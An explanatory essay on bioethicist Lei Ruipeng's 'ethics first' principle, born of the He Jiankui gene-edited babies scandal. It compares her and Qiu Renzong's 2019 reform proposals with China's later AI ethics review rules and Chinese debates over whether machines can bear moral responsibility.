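# Lei Ruipeng on the ethical governance of artificial intelligence in China

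## Lei Ruipeng, Qiu Renzong and the 2019 call to reform research ethics

Lei Ruipeng (雷瑞鹏) is a Chinese philosopher and bioethicist. She is a professor at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China (UESTC) in Chengdu, where she directs a research centre for science and technology ethics governance (科技伦理治理), meaning the institutions, rules and practices a society uses to identify and handle ethical problems in research and technology. Her most prominent publication is a commentary she and three colleagues published in Nature in May 2019, half a year after a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies. They wanted ethical scrutiny to come before risky research rather than after a scandal, a principle called "ethics first" (伦理先行). The principle comes from medicine, as does most of Lei's work. None of the books or research projects on her university CV has AI in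 its title.

### Lei and Qiu

Lei took a science degree before she turned to philosophy. According to her UESTC CV, *Lei Ruipeng*, she graduated from Huazhong Normal University in Wuhan in 1994, spent four years as a teaching assistant at a petroleum workers' college in Henan, and then returned for a Master of Philosophy. In 2001 she joined Huazhong University of Science and Technology (HUST), also in Wuhan, where she finished a doctorate in 2005 and became a full professor in 2015. From 2003 to 2005 she was a fellow at Harvard, in a programme on the ethics of biomedical research. By 2019 she was executive director of HUST's bioethics centre. Her books and projects deal with gene editing, xenotransplantation (putting animal organs or tissue into people), synthetic biology and biobanks.

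Lei moved to UESTC in 2023, and the university set up an Advanced Institute of Humanities and Social Sciences (AI-HSS) the following year. She was its vice dean by May 2026, when, according to UESTC's *Shenzhen Tech Bureau Delegation Led by Li Weiwei Visits AI-HSS* (2026), she briefed visiting officials on how the university reviews work in AI, quantum technology and biomedicine. UESTC's *Professor Lei Ruipeng Attends UNESCO International Conference on Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2025) records that the government appointed her to represent China at expert talks in Paris on a draft UNESCO recommendation.

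Qiu Renzong (邱仁宗), a philosopher of science at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, was in his mid-eighties in 2019. The Chinese press credits him with introducing bioethics to China, and UNESCO gave him its Avicenna Prize for Ethics in Science in 2009. He directed the HUST centre that Lei ran, and the two wrote together repeatedly on the gene-editing case.

### What an ethics committee does

Before a medical trial starts, the researchers send their plan to an ethics committee, usually a mix of physicians, scientists, ethicists, lawyers and lay members. The plan covers the procedures participants will undergo, the possible harms, the evidence from earlier laboratory and animal work, and the consent form. The committee weighs the risks against the expected benefit, checks the consent form, and looks for payments or pressure that could distort a participant's choice. It can approve the plan,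 require changes or refuse it, and it should monitor the trial once it is running.

Consent matters because the participant carries the risk, and a signature means little if the person did not understand that risk or was not free to decline. The committee has to be independent because researchers have careers and often money at stake, and tend to judge their own projects favorably. Approval has to come before the research starts because some harm is permanent. For example, a child whose genes have been edited cannot have the change undone and may pass it on.

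Much of this system arose after scandals. *China Needs Stronger Ethical Safeguards in Biomedicine*, a 2019 editorial in Scientific American, notes that the United States produced the Belmont Report, a founding statement of research ethics, only after the Tuskegee study. In that study, researchers followed untreated syphilis in Black men for 40 years without clearly informing them.

### The He Jiankui case

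On 26 November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to disable a protein through which HIV enters cells. The girls' father carried the virus. A third edited child was born later.

Investigators in Guangdong province published preliminary findings in January 2019. According to the summary by Au Kit-sing (區結成, 2019) in *科研與生命倫理的「國情」*, the scheme involved a forged ethics review document. It also used stand-ins to take blood tests for volunteers, because Chinese rules barred HIV carriers from assisted reproduction. Lei, Qiu and two colleagues thought the inquiry had missed a lot. In *Chinese Bioethicists Respond to the Case of He Jiankui* (Zhai, Lei and colleagues, 2019), they pointed out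 that He had not told the couples everything, had made them sign a confidentiality agreement, and had promised each couple 280,000 yuan (about $40,000). They considered the consent invalid regardless of what the couples had signed. Lei and Joy Zhang, a sociologist at the University of Kent, wrote in *Is Chinese Bioethics Ready to Move Forward from the CRISPR Baby Scandal?* (Zhang and Lei, 2023) that the consent form read more like a business contract to protect the researchers.

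*Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions* faults both the university and the hospital for a lack of effective review before He's study and of supervision afterwards. Zhang and Lei note that He had entered the study in a Chinese research database, but no authority examined the entry. The rules he broke were mostly departmental ones with weak penalties or none. In December 2019, a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine without a licence. In *Chinese Bioethicists*, Lei and Qiu (2020) called it "ridiculous" to reduce the affair to that offence, though they praised the court for trying to fill a gap in the law.

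These failures need different remedies. Better training for committee members won't stop someone from forging an approval form, because the real committee never sees the project. Someone outside the hospital has to check that the approval exists.

### The Nature commentary

The commentary, "Reboot ethics governance in China", appeared in May 2019. Lei wrote it with Qiu, Zhai Xiaomei of the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences and Zhu Wei of Fudan University. They accused He of secrecy but focused more on the environment that had encouraged him.

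The four called the problem *jigong jinli* (急功近利), the pursuit of quick success and short-term gain. Cohen (2019) reports their explanation in *Chinese bioethicists call for ‘reboot’ of biomedical regulation after country’s gene-edited baby scandal*, written for the journal Science. Reviewers, hiring committees and funders reward researchers who can claim to be first in Asia or the world, out of proportion to the value of the work. Researchers therefore chase fame and money, and treatments reach the clinic without solid basic research behind them. Oversight was also split among ministries. According to Wang Quan (2019), in *Nature Publish Commentary on the Ethics Governance of Science and Technology*, a HUST news report, the authors also objected to a habit of stressing cultural differences while ignoring the damage that technology can do.

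Three months earlier, in the Hastings Center essay, the same four had been more specific about the incentives. They blamed a policy that encourages university scientists to run businesses and share the profits with their universities (He Jiankui had eight biotech companies), and hospital rules that tie a doctor's promotion to papers in English, which some doctors buy from ghostwriters. They did not think China's political system explained the case, and cited the stem-cell scientist Hwang Woo-suk, who committed fraud in South Korea, a democracy.

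Thousands of Chinese researchers worked under the same incentives without creating gene-edited babies, so *jigong jinli* cannot be the whole cause of what He did. It better explains why nobody around him asked questions. The complaint has persisted. Qi (齐, 2026), in *前沿生命医学探索必须有伦理刹车*, wrote about a six-year-old girl who died after an experimental gene-editing treatment at a Shanghai hospital. *Governing at speed?*, a later analysis of cases in that city, again finds a short-termism that rewards quick results.

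The four authors made six recommendations.

**Regulation.** They asked the government to write ethical norms and interim rules, with help from scientists and bioethicists, before work on a risky technology goes ahead. They did not trust researchers to police themselves because of "potential conflicts of interest under market pressures", as quoted in Wang Xiaodong's *Bioethics experts call for more oversight* (2019). They wanted harsher penalties for offenders, up to exclusion from research, and they wanted the State Council, China's cabinet, to take over from the separate ministries, whose oversight they described as fragmented and hampered by "staff incompetence or resistance".

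**Registration.** Before a clinical trial begins, its plan, its ethics approval and the names of the scientists and institutions should go into a national registry open to the public. The stated aim was transparency. Qiu told Cohen that the registry could also publish the findings of misconduct investigations, for which China seemed to have no rules. Of the proposals, this one bears most directly on He's forged form, provided that someone checks the entries. Lei was still pressing the point in 2023. She had advised on drafting China's revised rules for ethics review in medicine and the life sciences, but she and Zhang complained that the rules only required researchers to record a project and did not oblige any authority to approve it.

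The 2019 call for reform recommended that the National Health Commission supervise every gene-editing centre and IVF clinic in the country, public or private, and check the progress of trials, their ethics approval and their consent procedures to make sure that they follow the rules. Including IVF clinics makes sense because a scientist who edits embryos cannot produce a pregnancy without one.

**Information.** The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences should inform research institutions across the country about the rules, proper consent and the state of the science. People thinking of joining a trial should have access to the same material. The authors expected better-informed researchers to spot illegal work sooner.

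Universities should teach bioethics and professional standards to students and everyone engaged in research, and science journalists should have training as well. The authors observed that bioethics in China was only about 30 years old.

The authors treated the last proposal, on discrimination, as a condition for allowing gene editing at all. A small number of Chinese scholars still described disabled people as "dysgenic", a burden on the quality of the population. If the people who write the rules think that way, the rules will not keep preventing disease separate from weeding out people seen as unwanted.

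AI is almost absent from the 2019 call. According to Scientific American, the authors wanted clear codes of conduct for gene editing, stem cells, mitochondrial transfer, neurotechnologies, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and xenotransplantation. The list does not include AI, and the summaries by Wang Quan and Wang Xiaodong do not mention it either. The measures the authors proposed, which involve clinics, trial registries and consent forms, are medical.

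### Ethics first, and a passage on AI

That summer, three of the four, Qiu, Lei and Zhai (2019), set out the general argument behind the proposals in *Lessons From the He Jiankui Incident*, an article for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. They wrote that emerging biotechnologies have three distinguishing features: great benefits alongside extraordinary risks, some of them for future generations; deep uncertainty about effects; and unprecedented ethical problems.

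The argument depends mainly on uncertainty. If the edited twins never catch HIV, nobody will know whether the editing protected them, or whether it made them more vulnerable to something else. Without such knowledge, a committee cannot compare risk with benefit, and parents cannot get the information they need to give valid consent. The authors therefore rejected the philosopher Max More's "proactionary principle", which favours wide freedom to experiment. They accepted that it might suit familiar technologies, but not ones with such uncertain effects.

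They proposed *lun li xian xing* (ethics first) instead. UESTC's *Dr. Lei Ruipeng* (2025) traces the concept to the Nature commentary and credits it with shaping central policy. According to the Issues article, it would require regulators to write separate rules for each technology before any project starts, after broad inquiry and debate, and to treat those rules as provisional because knowledge will change. Researchers would then need approval from their institution's committee, a provincial or municipal committee, and a national one.

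An expert interviewed in *Ethics reviews need upgrade, experts say* (Zhang Zhihao, 2019) claimed that review on several levels would have prevented He Jiankui's experiment, since national approval would have been nearly impossible to get. That reasoning holds for a scientist who applies for approval, but He Jiankui forged his, so three levels of review would have stopped him only if the clinic had been obliged to confirm the national decision. Zhai, who supported the idea, told Zhang that Chinese scientists had debated it for some time without agreeing, and that China's ethics boards were too few and too weak. Adding levels would require more reviewers, and the country was already short of them.

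The authors also asked scientists to publish early and negative results. He Jiankui claimed to have done many animal experiments but had published none, so outsiders had no warning of what he was planning.

In February the four had argued that germline editing (making genetic changes that descendants inherit) was permissible in principle to prevent grave genetic disease, but had called for a moratorium on its use in reproduction. They classed He's experiment as enhancement because the embryos were healthy. A reader replied on the Hastings Center's site that He was trying to prevent disease, and that the real question was whether a safer method existed, such as washing the sperm.

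The Issues article lists "the application of artificial intelligence (AI) to medicine" last among the technologies that need careful scrutiny. Qiu, Lei and Zhai used it to illustrate unprecedented ethical problems. They expected AI to help with earlier diagnosis, treatment decisions and the tracking of epidemics. They also warned that data sorted by race, gender or income can build racist or sexist assumptions into predictions, and that past behaviour may be a poor guide to what people do in a bioterror attack or a new epidemic. They did not include AI among the technologies for which they planned to draft regulations.

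### Reception

Foreign bioethicists admired the Nature commentary, largely for its frankness. In comments to Cohen, Alta Charo of the University of Wisconsin called it "remarkable" that the four had published in so prominent a place, and Arthur Caplan of New York University called them "courageous". Zhai presented it less as dissent, telling Wang Xiaodong that one reason for choosing Nature was to show that both the government and the country's ethicists were resolved to improve compliance.

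The Issues article drew more criticism in *Expanding the CRISPR Conversation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. An emerita professor at Albert Einstein College of Medicine supported the proposals but asked who the "public stakeholders" in the new system would be and whether they would include ordinary citizens. Respondents from Dalian University of Technology and Renmin University called the article a narrow, elite view and noted that nobody had seriously sought the opinion of the AIDS charity that introduced 50 potential volunteers to He. The objection has some force, since the 2019 proposals give experts and officials a much larger role than patients.

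Lei later tried to open up the discussion. In February 2023, she and Joy Zhang's group held an online meeting where scientists and ethicists, including at least 70 Chinese academics, questioned He Jiankui, who was by then out of prison. He declined to answer. In *Chinese Academics Are Becoming a Force for Good Governance*, Zhang, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel (2023) report that within 36 hours He Jiankui had stopped advertising his new gene therapy to patients, and that Lei came under "immense pressure" in China for leading the event.

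## What Lei and Qiu say about AI risk and responsibility

Lei and Qiu treat AI as one of several emerging technologies. Their 2019 article with Zhai discusses medical AI briefly, and Qiu added some remarks of his own at a forum published in 2020. Lei and Qiu's general arguments about uncertainty and harm could also apply to AI, but they developed them for gene editing and other biomedical research, and some fit AI poorly. Several other Chinese philosophers have argued over whether a machine can be morally responsible, but those arguments are not Lei's or Qiu's.

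### Uncertainty and dual use

*Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions*, which Lei wrote in 2023 with Liao Bohua and Ma Yonghui, is about ethics dumping, in which researchers go to a country with weaker oversight to run a study that their own country would not allow. Without naming AI, the three describe this century's emerging technologies as highly uncertain and open to dual use, and expect them to raise new ethical problems.

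"Dual use" means that the same knowledge can serve good and bad ends. For example, a method for making a virus more infectious may help both vaccine researchers and someone who wants a weapon. Liao, Ma and Lei mention dual use together with uncertainty, but the two need different remedies. More research reduces uncertainty, but it does not reduce the risk of misuse and can increase it, since a reliable method is also more useful to a criminal. The 2019 proposals mostly address uncertainty, through provisional rules, several levels of review and early publication of negative results. An ethics committee protects the people in a study but does not oversee anyone who later misuses the findings. Similarly, a committee that approves an AI project at the start cannot foresee what users will do with the finished system.

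The three authors want China to set up several national research institutions for science and technology ethics governance, chosen from existing universities and institutes, which would advise the government as a network of think tanks. They also want the field to have a recognised place among academic disciplines, with undergraduate courses in applied ethics, law and political science. Lei runs a centre of this kind, so she has an interest in the recommendation. It is still reasonable because China had so few qualified reviewers in 2019, though training many more would take years.

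UESTC lists *Research on Ethical Governance of Emerging Technologies in China* among Lei's books. One of her projects, for the Guangzhou National Laboratory, is related to AI because it studies biomedical big data, which medical AI learns from. She has advised the National Institute of Health Medical Big Data since 2019. According to UESTC's *Professor Lei Ruipeng from AI-HSS Moderates Thematic Session* (2025), she chaired a panel in Paris at a conference run by iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition. Speakers from Australia, Brazil, the United States and India discussed how the current governance system excludes the Global South.

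### Qiu at the 2020 forum

The National Science Review, a Chinese journal published in English, held an online forum on research ethics, which Jia (2020) published as *Research ethics*. According to its abstract, the organisers wanted to know whether principles developed mainly for the life sciences would work equally well for AI. Three scientists and three bioethicists or philosophers took part, including Qiu and Zhai. Lei did not take part, so Qiu's remarks are his alone.

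Qiu again argued for considering ethics first, which he called "ethical thinking ahead" in English, and for separate rules for each technology. He thought attitudes were an obstacle. When he helped to draft the 863 Program, a state plan for high technology, some policymakers held that it was time to advance science, not to discuss ethics. He had also heard people argue that strict oversight abroad gave China a chance to move faster under looser rules at home. He again criticized the policies that push scientists to make money, and asked the government to revoke them. This complaint seems to apply to AI at least as well as to medicine, since AI companies also gain a great deal from being first.

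When Qiu addressed AI directly, he criticised his own profession. He said that Chinese ethicists had not looked closely enough at AI in practice and that very few of them attended international conferences on AI ethics. He borrowed Mao's slogan "no investigation, no right to speak". He advised China to draft tentative standards that took foreign guidelines into account, invite outside experts to debate them, and work slowly toward binding rules of its own.

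The criticism was partly fair. Hou Naizhen (侯乃禎, 2022), in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*, surveys Chinese writing on AI ethics from July 2017 to January 2021 and describes an active field. But much of the work Hou picks out is about whether a robot could be a subject, or what Confucian ethics would require of one. Little of it examines particular hospitals or companies that use AI. Hou did not attempt a full count, so the survey can't show how typical this was.

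To weigh harm against benefit, Qiu drew on the Nuremberg Code, the rules on human experiments that followed the crimes of Nazi doctors. He took from it the principles that research must be useful to society, with the risks as small and the benefits as large as possible, and that nobody may take part without informed consent.

These principles work well when a researcher can list the participants. They are much harder to apply to a hiring program that sorts thousands of applicants who never enrolled as participants. The developer can still try to reduce the risks, but the employer may benefit while the applicants are harmed, and a consent form cannot settle whether that is acceptable.

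Zeng Yi, an AI scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made a related point at the forum, though not in reply to Qiu. Life scientists have guidelines for their experiments. Zeng said AI ethics has to cover research, development and application, and so "we must regulate not only AI researchers but also their products". Qiu's demand for separate rules is compatible with this. Duan Weiwen, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, was more specific about what such rules might contain. Duan said that before an algorithm comes into wide use, people need assurance that it is transparent and that they can interpret what it does.

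Mu-ming Poo, the neurobiologist who chaired the forum, doubted that rules would achieve much without strict supervision and punishment. Qiu's own example supports this view. Qiu said the health ministry already had detailed rules on ethics review, but nobody enforced them effectively, and some people avoided them out of self-interest.

### Loss of human control

Most of the harms that Lei and Qiu describe come from people. Scientists rush, institutions fail to carry out checks, and old prejudices in data shape new predictions. In their passage on medical AI, they do not discuss whether a system might escape human control. At the forum, Qiu focused on rules, training and incentives.

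Other Chinese scholars have discussed loss of control for years and disagree about it. Hou reports that in 2019 Chen Xiaoping, who heads the AI ethics committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, saw no prospect of AI ruling humanity in the short term. Chen accepted that people must face the risk in the long term, but wanted scientific study of it instead of speculation. On more immediate problems such as privacy, Chen argued that slowing an industry only delays the solutions, which is close to the opposite of ethics first.

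The philosopher Zhao Tingyang was more alarmed, arguing in 2018 that a super-AI able to invent languages and reflect on its own system as a whole would be a fatal danger. Zhao proposed building in a self-destruct program. Du Yanyong had suggested in 2016 that people limit both the uses of AI and its level of intelligence. Wang Tian'en (2020) discussed Nick Bostrom's work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity as a whole. Wang doubted that engineers could simply give a machine human values, since it is hard to say even which values people should hold, and hoped that a future super-AI would help with such problems. This looks circular, because people would have to trust the machine before solving the problem that makes it untrustworthy.

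The subject has since become established in Chinese universities. Tsinghua University's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Ethics and Governance* (2026) includes extreme AI risks among its core research areas. In July 2026 Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (杨庆峰等, 2026) published *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a Fudan University report on risk and ethics in the age of superintelligence. Duan was one of its expert advisers, but neither Lei nor Qiu was among the advisers or the writing group.

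Ethics first seems to apply strongly to loss of control. The 2019 argument for it rests on deep uncertainty and irreversible harm, and an AI system that people could no longer correct would involve both. However, the timing differs from gene editing. No edited child is born until someone transfers an embryo, so there is an obvious moment to ask for permission. AI developers may not know what a system can do until they have built and tested it, so a committee that reviewed only the plan would have to guess at the system's capabilities.

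### Can a machine be responsible?

In the He Jiankui case, Lei and Qiu held institutions and incentives responsible as well as He himself. They didn't need to ask whether CRISPR was responsible, because it does nothing until someone uses it. Whether AI can be responsible is less obvious. Cheng (2025), a philosopher at the China Research Institute for Science Popularization, writes that robots and self-driving vehicles increasingly act on their own but lack human-like consciousness and moral intent, and that people have traditionally held only agents with a will of their own responsible.

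A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be answerable for what it does. Liu Yong'an argued in 2021 that present AI does not qualify. Neither Lei nor Qiu appears in Hou's account of this debate. Liu's argument, as Hou summarises it, runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent must have phenomenal consciousness, which means that there is something it is like to be that agent. Without it, a being has no first-person view from which to reflect on itself, no empathy and no real emotion.
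2. Phenomenal consciousness needs a physical basis of the kind that living organisms have, and AI is not a living organism.
3. When AI behaves as if it had a mind, the behaviour is only functional. Observers see it from outside, and it does not show that there is any experience inside.
4. Present AI therefore lacks phenomenal consciousness, and so it is not a moral agent.

Much of Liu's argument depends on the claim about living organisms, which is contestable. All the clear cases of consciousness are animals, but this doesn't prove that nothing else could be conscious. If consciousness does require biology, no future AI made of silicon could have it either, so Liu's conclusion about present systems is too modest. The point about behaviour is weaker still. People also observe one another from outside, so the lack of an inside view doesn't prove that AI lacks consciousness. Liu has good grounds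 for saying that AI's behaviour doesn't establish consciousness, but weaker grounds for saying that AI has none.

Semler (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, disputes the first step of Liu's argument in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. Semler argues that a being could have the key capacities for moral agency without being conscious. These include the ability to act, a grasp of moral concepts and responsiveness to moral reasons. If Semler is right, Liu's argument fails even if no machine is ever conscious. Someone would still have to show that existing AI has these capacities.

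A defender of Liu could reply that a machine without feeling only imitates a response to moral reasons. Fu Changzhen (2019) makes a similar distinction from a Confucian starting point, arguing that a robot can react to a situation as if moved but lacks the natural feeling on which human responsibility depends. The reply is strongest where responsibility involves guilt or punishment, because it is hard to see what it would mean to punish something that cannot suffer. It is weaker on the narrower question of whether a system can recognise that an action would be wrong and hold back for that reason. Semler seems to have the stronger argument on that question, and Liu would need to explain what consciousness adds.

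Wu Tongli (2020) proposes a less demanding condition for moral agency. Wu argues that an AI has real autonomy if it can judge a situation for itself and adjust its rules in order to decide, and that people should recognise such an AI as a moral agent. This condition seems too weak. A trading program may adjust its own rules without considering anyone's interests, so independence from instructions can't be enough. Semler's condition that an agent respond to moral reasons would exclude it.

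### Who answers for the harm

If AI cannot be held responsible for harm, people must be. Duan (2017), also in Hou's survey, calls AI a "pseudo-subject" because it imitates the functions of a subject only as people designed it to, and has no will or self-awareness. Duan objects to framing the issue as humans against machines, and considers the relationship between whoever controls the system, the AI with its designers, and ordinary users to be what matters. Duan would separate responsibility for control from responsibility for design, and holds that designers have a duty to society as well as to their customers.

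Suppose a hospital uses a diagnostic program that often misses a disease in women because its designers trained it mostly on men's records. The designers are responsible for choosing that data and for failing to test the program on women. The hospital is responsible for relying on the program without checking it, or without letting a doctor overrule it. Qiu, Lei and Zhai feared this kind of error when they wrote about skewed medical data, although they didn't divide the blame this way.

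JeeLoo Liu's "Confucian robotic ethics" would keep people in charge by limiting what the machine may do. Liu's first rule requires a robot to fulfil its assigned role. In the trolley problem, where turning a runaway trolley would kill one person and save five, a robot employed as the driver or conductor would turn it, but a robot with any other job would do nothing. Whoever assigns the roles therefore bears a heavy responsibility. Fang Xudong (2020) objected that the rule could make robots morally indifferent, since a robot that keeps to its job may ignore a person in danger whom any decent bystander would help.

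Luo and Li give AI a higher status in *The Possibility of Responsibility Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describing it as developing from a tool into a "quasi-subject" that shapes how people perceive and act on moral questions. They want an ethics of responsibility that does not put humans at the centre. They propose designing systems around ethical values, responding to problems throughout the whole process and sharing governance among many parties, but people would still have to carry out these measures.

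So the dispute over consciousness may matter less than either side suggests. A hospital remains responsible for a negligent surgeon although the surgeon is a moral agent. Similarly, a developer could share the blame for a machine's actions even if Semler and Wu were right about what machines can be. The case is harder when the designers tested the system properly and the hospital supervised it properly, but it still caused a harm that nobody foresaw. Under Duan's division, it is not obvious that anyone is at fault. One partial answer, based on ethics first, is that those who choose to deploy a system while its effects are uncertain should agree beforehand who will compensate the people it injures. Lei and Qiu did not apply ethics first this way in their 2019 article.

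## Ethics review of AI: their proposals and China's official rules

In practice, Chinese officials have settled the question that divides Liu Yong'an and Wu Tongli. Under the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms for AI, humans bear the final responsibility, regardless of what a machine is. People must be free to refuse an AI service, stop interacting with it or halt the system at any time. The norms apply to those who manage, develop, supply or use AI. They also warn against *jigong jinli* (chasing quick success) in AI policy, an idiom Lei and her co-authors had used about Chinese biomedicine.

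### From principles to a review system

The ministry had already issued its Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI in 2019. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* lists them as one of three comprehensive, government-backed documents on AI ethics, along with the Beijing AI Principles and an industry self-discipline pledge. All three endorse inclusivity and sharing. Such principles set goals for developers, but someone still has to check whether developers have met them.

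The 2022 *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (translated by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, 2025) give universities, hospitals, research institutes and companies the main responsibility for reviewing their own work. AI is a priority field, along with medicine and the life sciences. The first requirement listed is "ethics first", which means preventing problems at the source and paying attention to ethics throughout a project. The list also includes "agile governance", which means adjusting the rules quickly as risks change.

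The working rules are in the 2023 Measures, which took effect on 1 December that year. An institution that works in AI, medicine or the life sciences must set up an ethics committee if its research involves an ethically "sensitive" field, a term the Measures don't define. If it has no committee, or its committee can't handle the project, it must commission a qualified committee elsewhere.

A committee needs at least seven members, including scientists, experts in ethics and law, and people from outside the institution, and it must have both men and women. It weighs risks against benefits, as medical committees do. When research uses algorithms, it also examines how the researchers handle data, whether the system is fair, transparent, reliable and controllable, and how the researchers plan to respond to an emergency. It normally has 30 days to decide. After approval, it must check on the project,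 generally at least once a year, and can suspend or stop it.

Some projects also need expert re-review. The Measures list seven kinds, three of which concern AI:

- systems that combine human and machine and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings that involve risks to safety or health.

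For these projects, the committee's approval is only preliminary. The institution must apply to a provincial department or a ministry, which appoints at least five experts, none of them from the original committee. Two thirds of the experts must agree. The committee then has to check the project about every six months.

### The 2026 AI measures

In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and other bodies published a draft specifically for AI, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. The final version, which is still a trial, has "review and services" in its title instead. Ten government departments issued it on 20 March 2026, with immediate effect, and MIIT announced it on 3 April, as Xinhua reported in *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026).

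The AI measures keep the 2023 procedure but make the review more specific. Applicants must describe how the algorithm works, where the data came from, how they will test the system and who is expected to use it. The committee then assesses human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, traceability and privacy. For example, it checks whether users can intervene in the system's basic operation, whether the developer keeps adequate logs, and whether there are safeguards against "algorithmic exploitation". Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) connects that phrase with drivers and couriers whose work an app controls. It also overstates the measures' scope by reading them as requiring a committee at every organisation that develops AI, since the relevant article refers back to the 2023 rule and its "sensitive field" condition.

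Local authorities can set up centres, mainly for smaller companies, that review clients' projects, train staff and give advice. A centre can't do both the first review and the re-review of the same project.

Under an important exception in Article 26, an AI project can skip expert re-review if it already goes through registration, filing or official approval, and if that procedure covers ethics. The article names recommendation algorithms, generative AI and deep synthesis, the technology behind deepfakes. Many of the most widely used AI products could therefore avoid the second review, though not the first. That seems reasonable if the officials who receive a filing actually examine the ethics. Zhang and Lei used Article 26's word for filing, *bei'an*, when they complained that researchers could record a medical project without anyone approving it, and the same concern applies to AI.

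The list of AI projects that need re-review has not grown since 2023; an explainer in China Electronics News in April 2026 gave the same three categories. In May, MIIT began a pilot in provinces that host national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), which also mentioned algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as growing risks. By late August, a vice minister had told reporters that several cities were being organised to carry out reviews, as *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reports. The rules are in force, but the government is still working out how to apply them.

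MIIT has also worked on AI ethics internationally. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) describes a plan, released in Shanghai in July, for countries to govern AI throughout its life cycle and match controls to the level of risk.

### How the rules compare with the 2019 proposals

Lei does not appear to have commented publicly on the 2023 Measures or the AI measures. She and Zhang mentioned the 2022 Opinions briefly, crediting them with leading to a task force on ethics teaching in universities. They assessed in detail the separate rules for medical and life-science research that China issued in February 2023, on which Lei had advised. They welcomed the rules' wider scope, which covered embryos, health records and behavioural data, and the penalties for using one hospital's approval at another. They also thought new rules would not be enough unless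 Chinese academics could discuss controversial cases openly.

The official rules largely match what Lei and her co-authors wanted on timing. Researchers may not start a project that needs review until it is approved. This applies even in an emergency, though the committee then normally decides within 72 hours. The rules are less close to their proposals on two points. Most AI projects need approval only from their own institution, not at the three levels that Zhai, Lei and Qiu proposed. Lei and her co-authors also wanted the rules for each technology to come before the technology itself. China's AI measures came in 2026, when, according to the same vice minister, AI had already spread through the whole industrial chain from research to maintenance.

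Independence is a bigger gap. The 2019 authors did not trust researchers to police themselves, yet the committee belongs to the institution whose work it judges and depends on it for staff, office and money. The institution must protect the committee's independence and include outsiders, but the Measures set no minimum number, so two outsiders might sit with a dozen of the institution's own staff. The voting rule is also lenient. Zhou Weijia, Sun Yue and Zhou Jiyin (2024), writing on the Measures in the journal Chinese Medical Ethics, note that medical committees need the votes of more than half of all their members, while the 2023 Measures require two thirds of those who attend. Five members make a quorum, so a committee of fifteen could approve an AI project with four votes, while a medical committee of that size would need eight. Zhou and colleagues fairly defend the change as practical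 for small or new committees, but it means a few members can more easily approve a project on their own.

Expert re-review is more independent because a government body picks the experts, but the institution's own committee decides whether a project belongs on the list. Zhou and colleagues think it unrealistic to rely on researchers and institutions to seek review voluntarily, because some will deliberately avoid it and others will overlook the requirement.

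The 2019 commentary called for "severe" penalties, up to exclusion from research. The 2022 Opinions partly meet this demand by allowing authorities to stop a project, recover its funding, withdraw honours and professional certificates, and bar an offender from government-funded research for a period. The 2023 Measures list forged approvals and unauthorised projects among the violations but leave the punishment to other laws. The AI measures do the same, referring to the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. A ban on public funding matters less to a company that uses its own money than to a university scientist. The institution is the first to investigate its own staff, and it may prefer to avoid publicity. If the institution or its head is under suspicion, a higher authority investigates instead.

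The proposals and the rules differ most on public disclosure. Lei and her colleagues wanted a public registry that researchers would fill in before a trial began. The 2023 Measures require institutions to register each listed project on a national platform within 30 days after approval, including its plan and the results of both reviews. Unlisted projects need no entry. The platform serves regulators, and the AI measures provide for ministries to share the information with each other. Committees are supposed to publish their procedures, but neither set of rules requires anyone to publish the entries, so an outside scientist who might notice a flaw in a plan has no right to see it.

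### Illustration: a hospital model trained on patient records

Suppose a hospital wants to train a model on several years of patient records to predict which emergency patients will need intensive care. The steps in this hypothetical example follow the 2023 Measures.

1. The project needs review because it uses people's personal data. The hospital already has a medical ethics committee, which can take it on if the members can judge the data and the algorithm as well as the medicine.
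2. The lead researcher submits the plan, the source of the records, a risk assessment, an emergency plan, the funding sources, a statement of conflicts of interest and the consent arrangements.
3. The committee asks whether the hospital obtained and protected the records lawfully, and whether the model is fair and reliable. It might find that the records contain few elderly rural patients and require a separate test on that group before it approves the project.
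4. The committee decides whether the model is on the list. If it only shows a doctor a risk score, probably not. If it assigns the beds itself, it looks like a highly autonomous system in a setting with health risks, and outside experts must re-review it.
5. After approval, the committee checks the project within a year, or within six months if it is on the list. The researcher has to report any change that could alter the risks.

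*医学人工智能研究伦理审查实施路径探析*, a 2025 proposal for reviewing medical AI, recommends including software engineers and computer scientists in the review and adapting it to the type of study.

The hospital might avoid all five steps because Article 32 of the medical rules exempts some research on anonymised information from review. Zhang and Lei feared that such a broad exemption would become a loophole as research moved beyond hospitals and universities. The 2023 Measures let a ministry's special rules for its own field take precedence if they fit the spirit of the Measures, so the hospital could claim the exemption if it removed the names from its records. A regulator could reply that the model still needs review because it poses risks to health.

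The regulator would have the better argument. Removing names protects the patients whose records trained the model, but not a future patient who waits too long for a bed because the model wrongly ranked them as low-risk.

### Harm after release

Medical-style review is hard to apply to AI mainly because that future patient, like the job applicants whom a hiring program sorts, never enrolled in a study or consented to the risk. If the hospital sells its model to forty others, most of the people the model affects will be at hospitals the committee has never considered.

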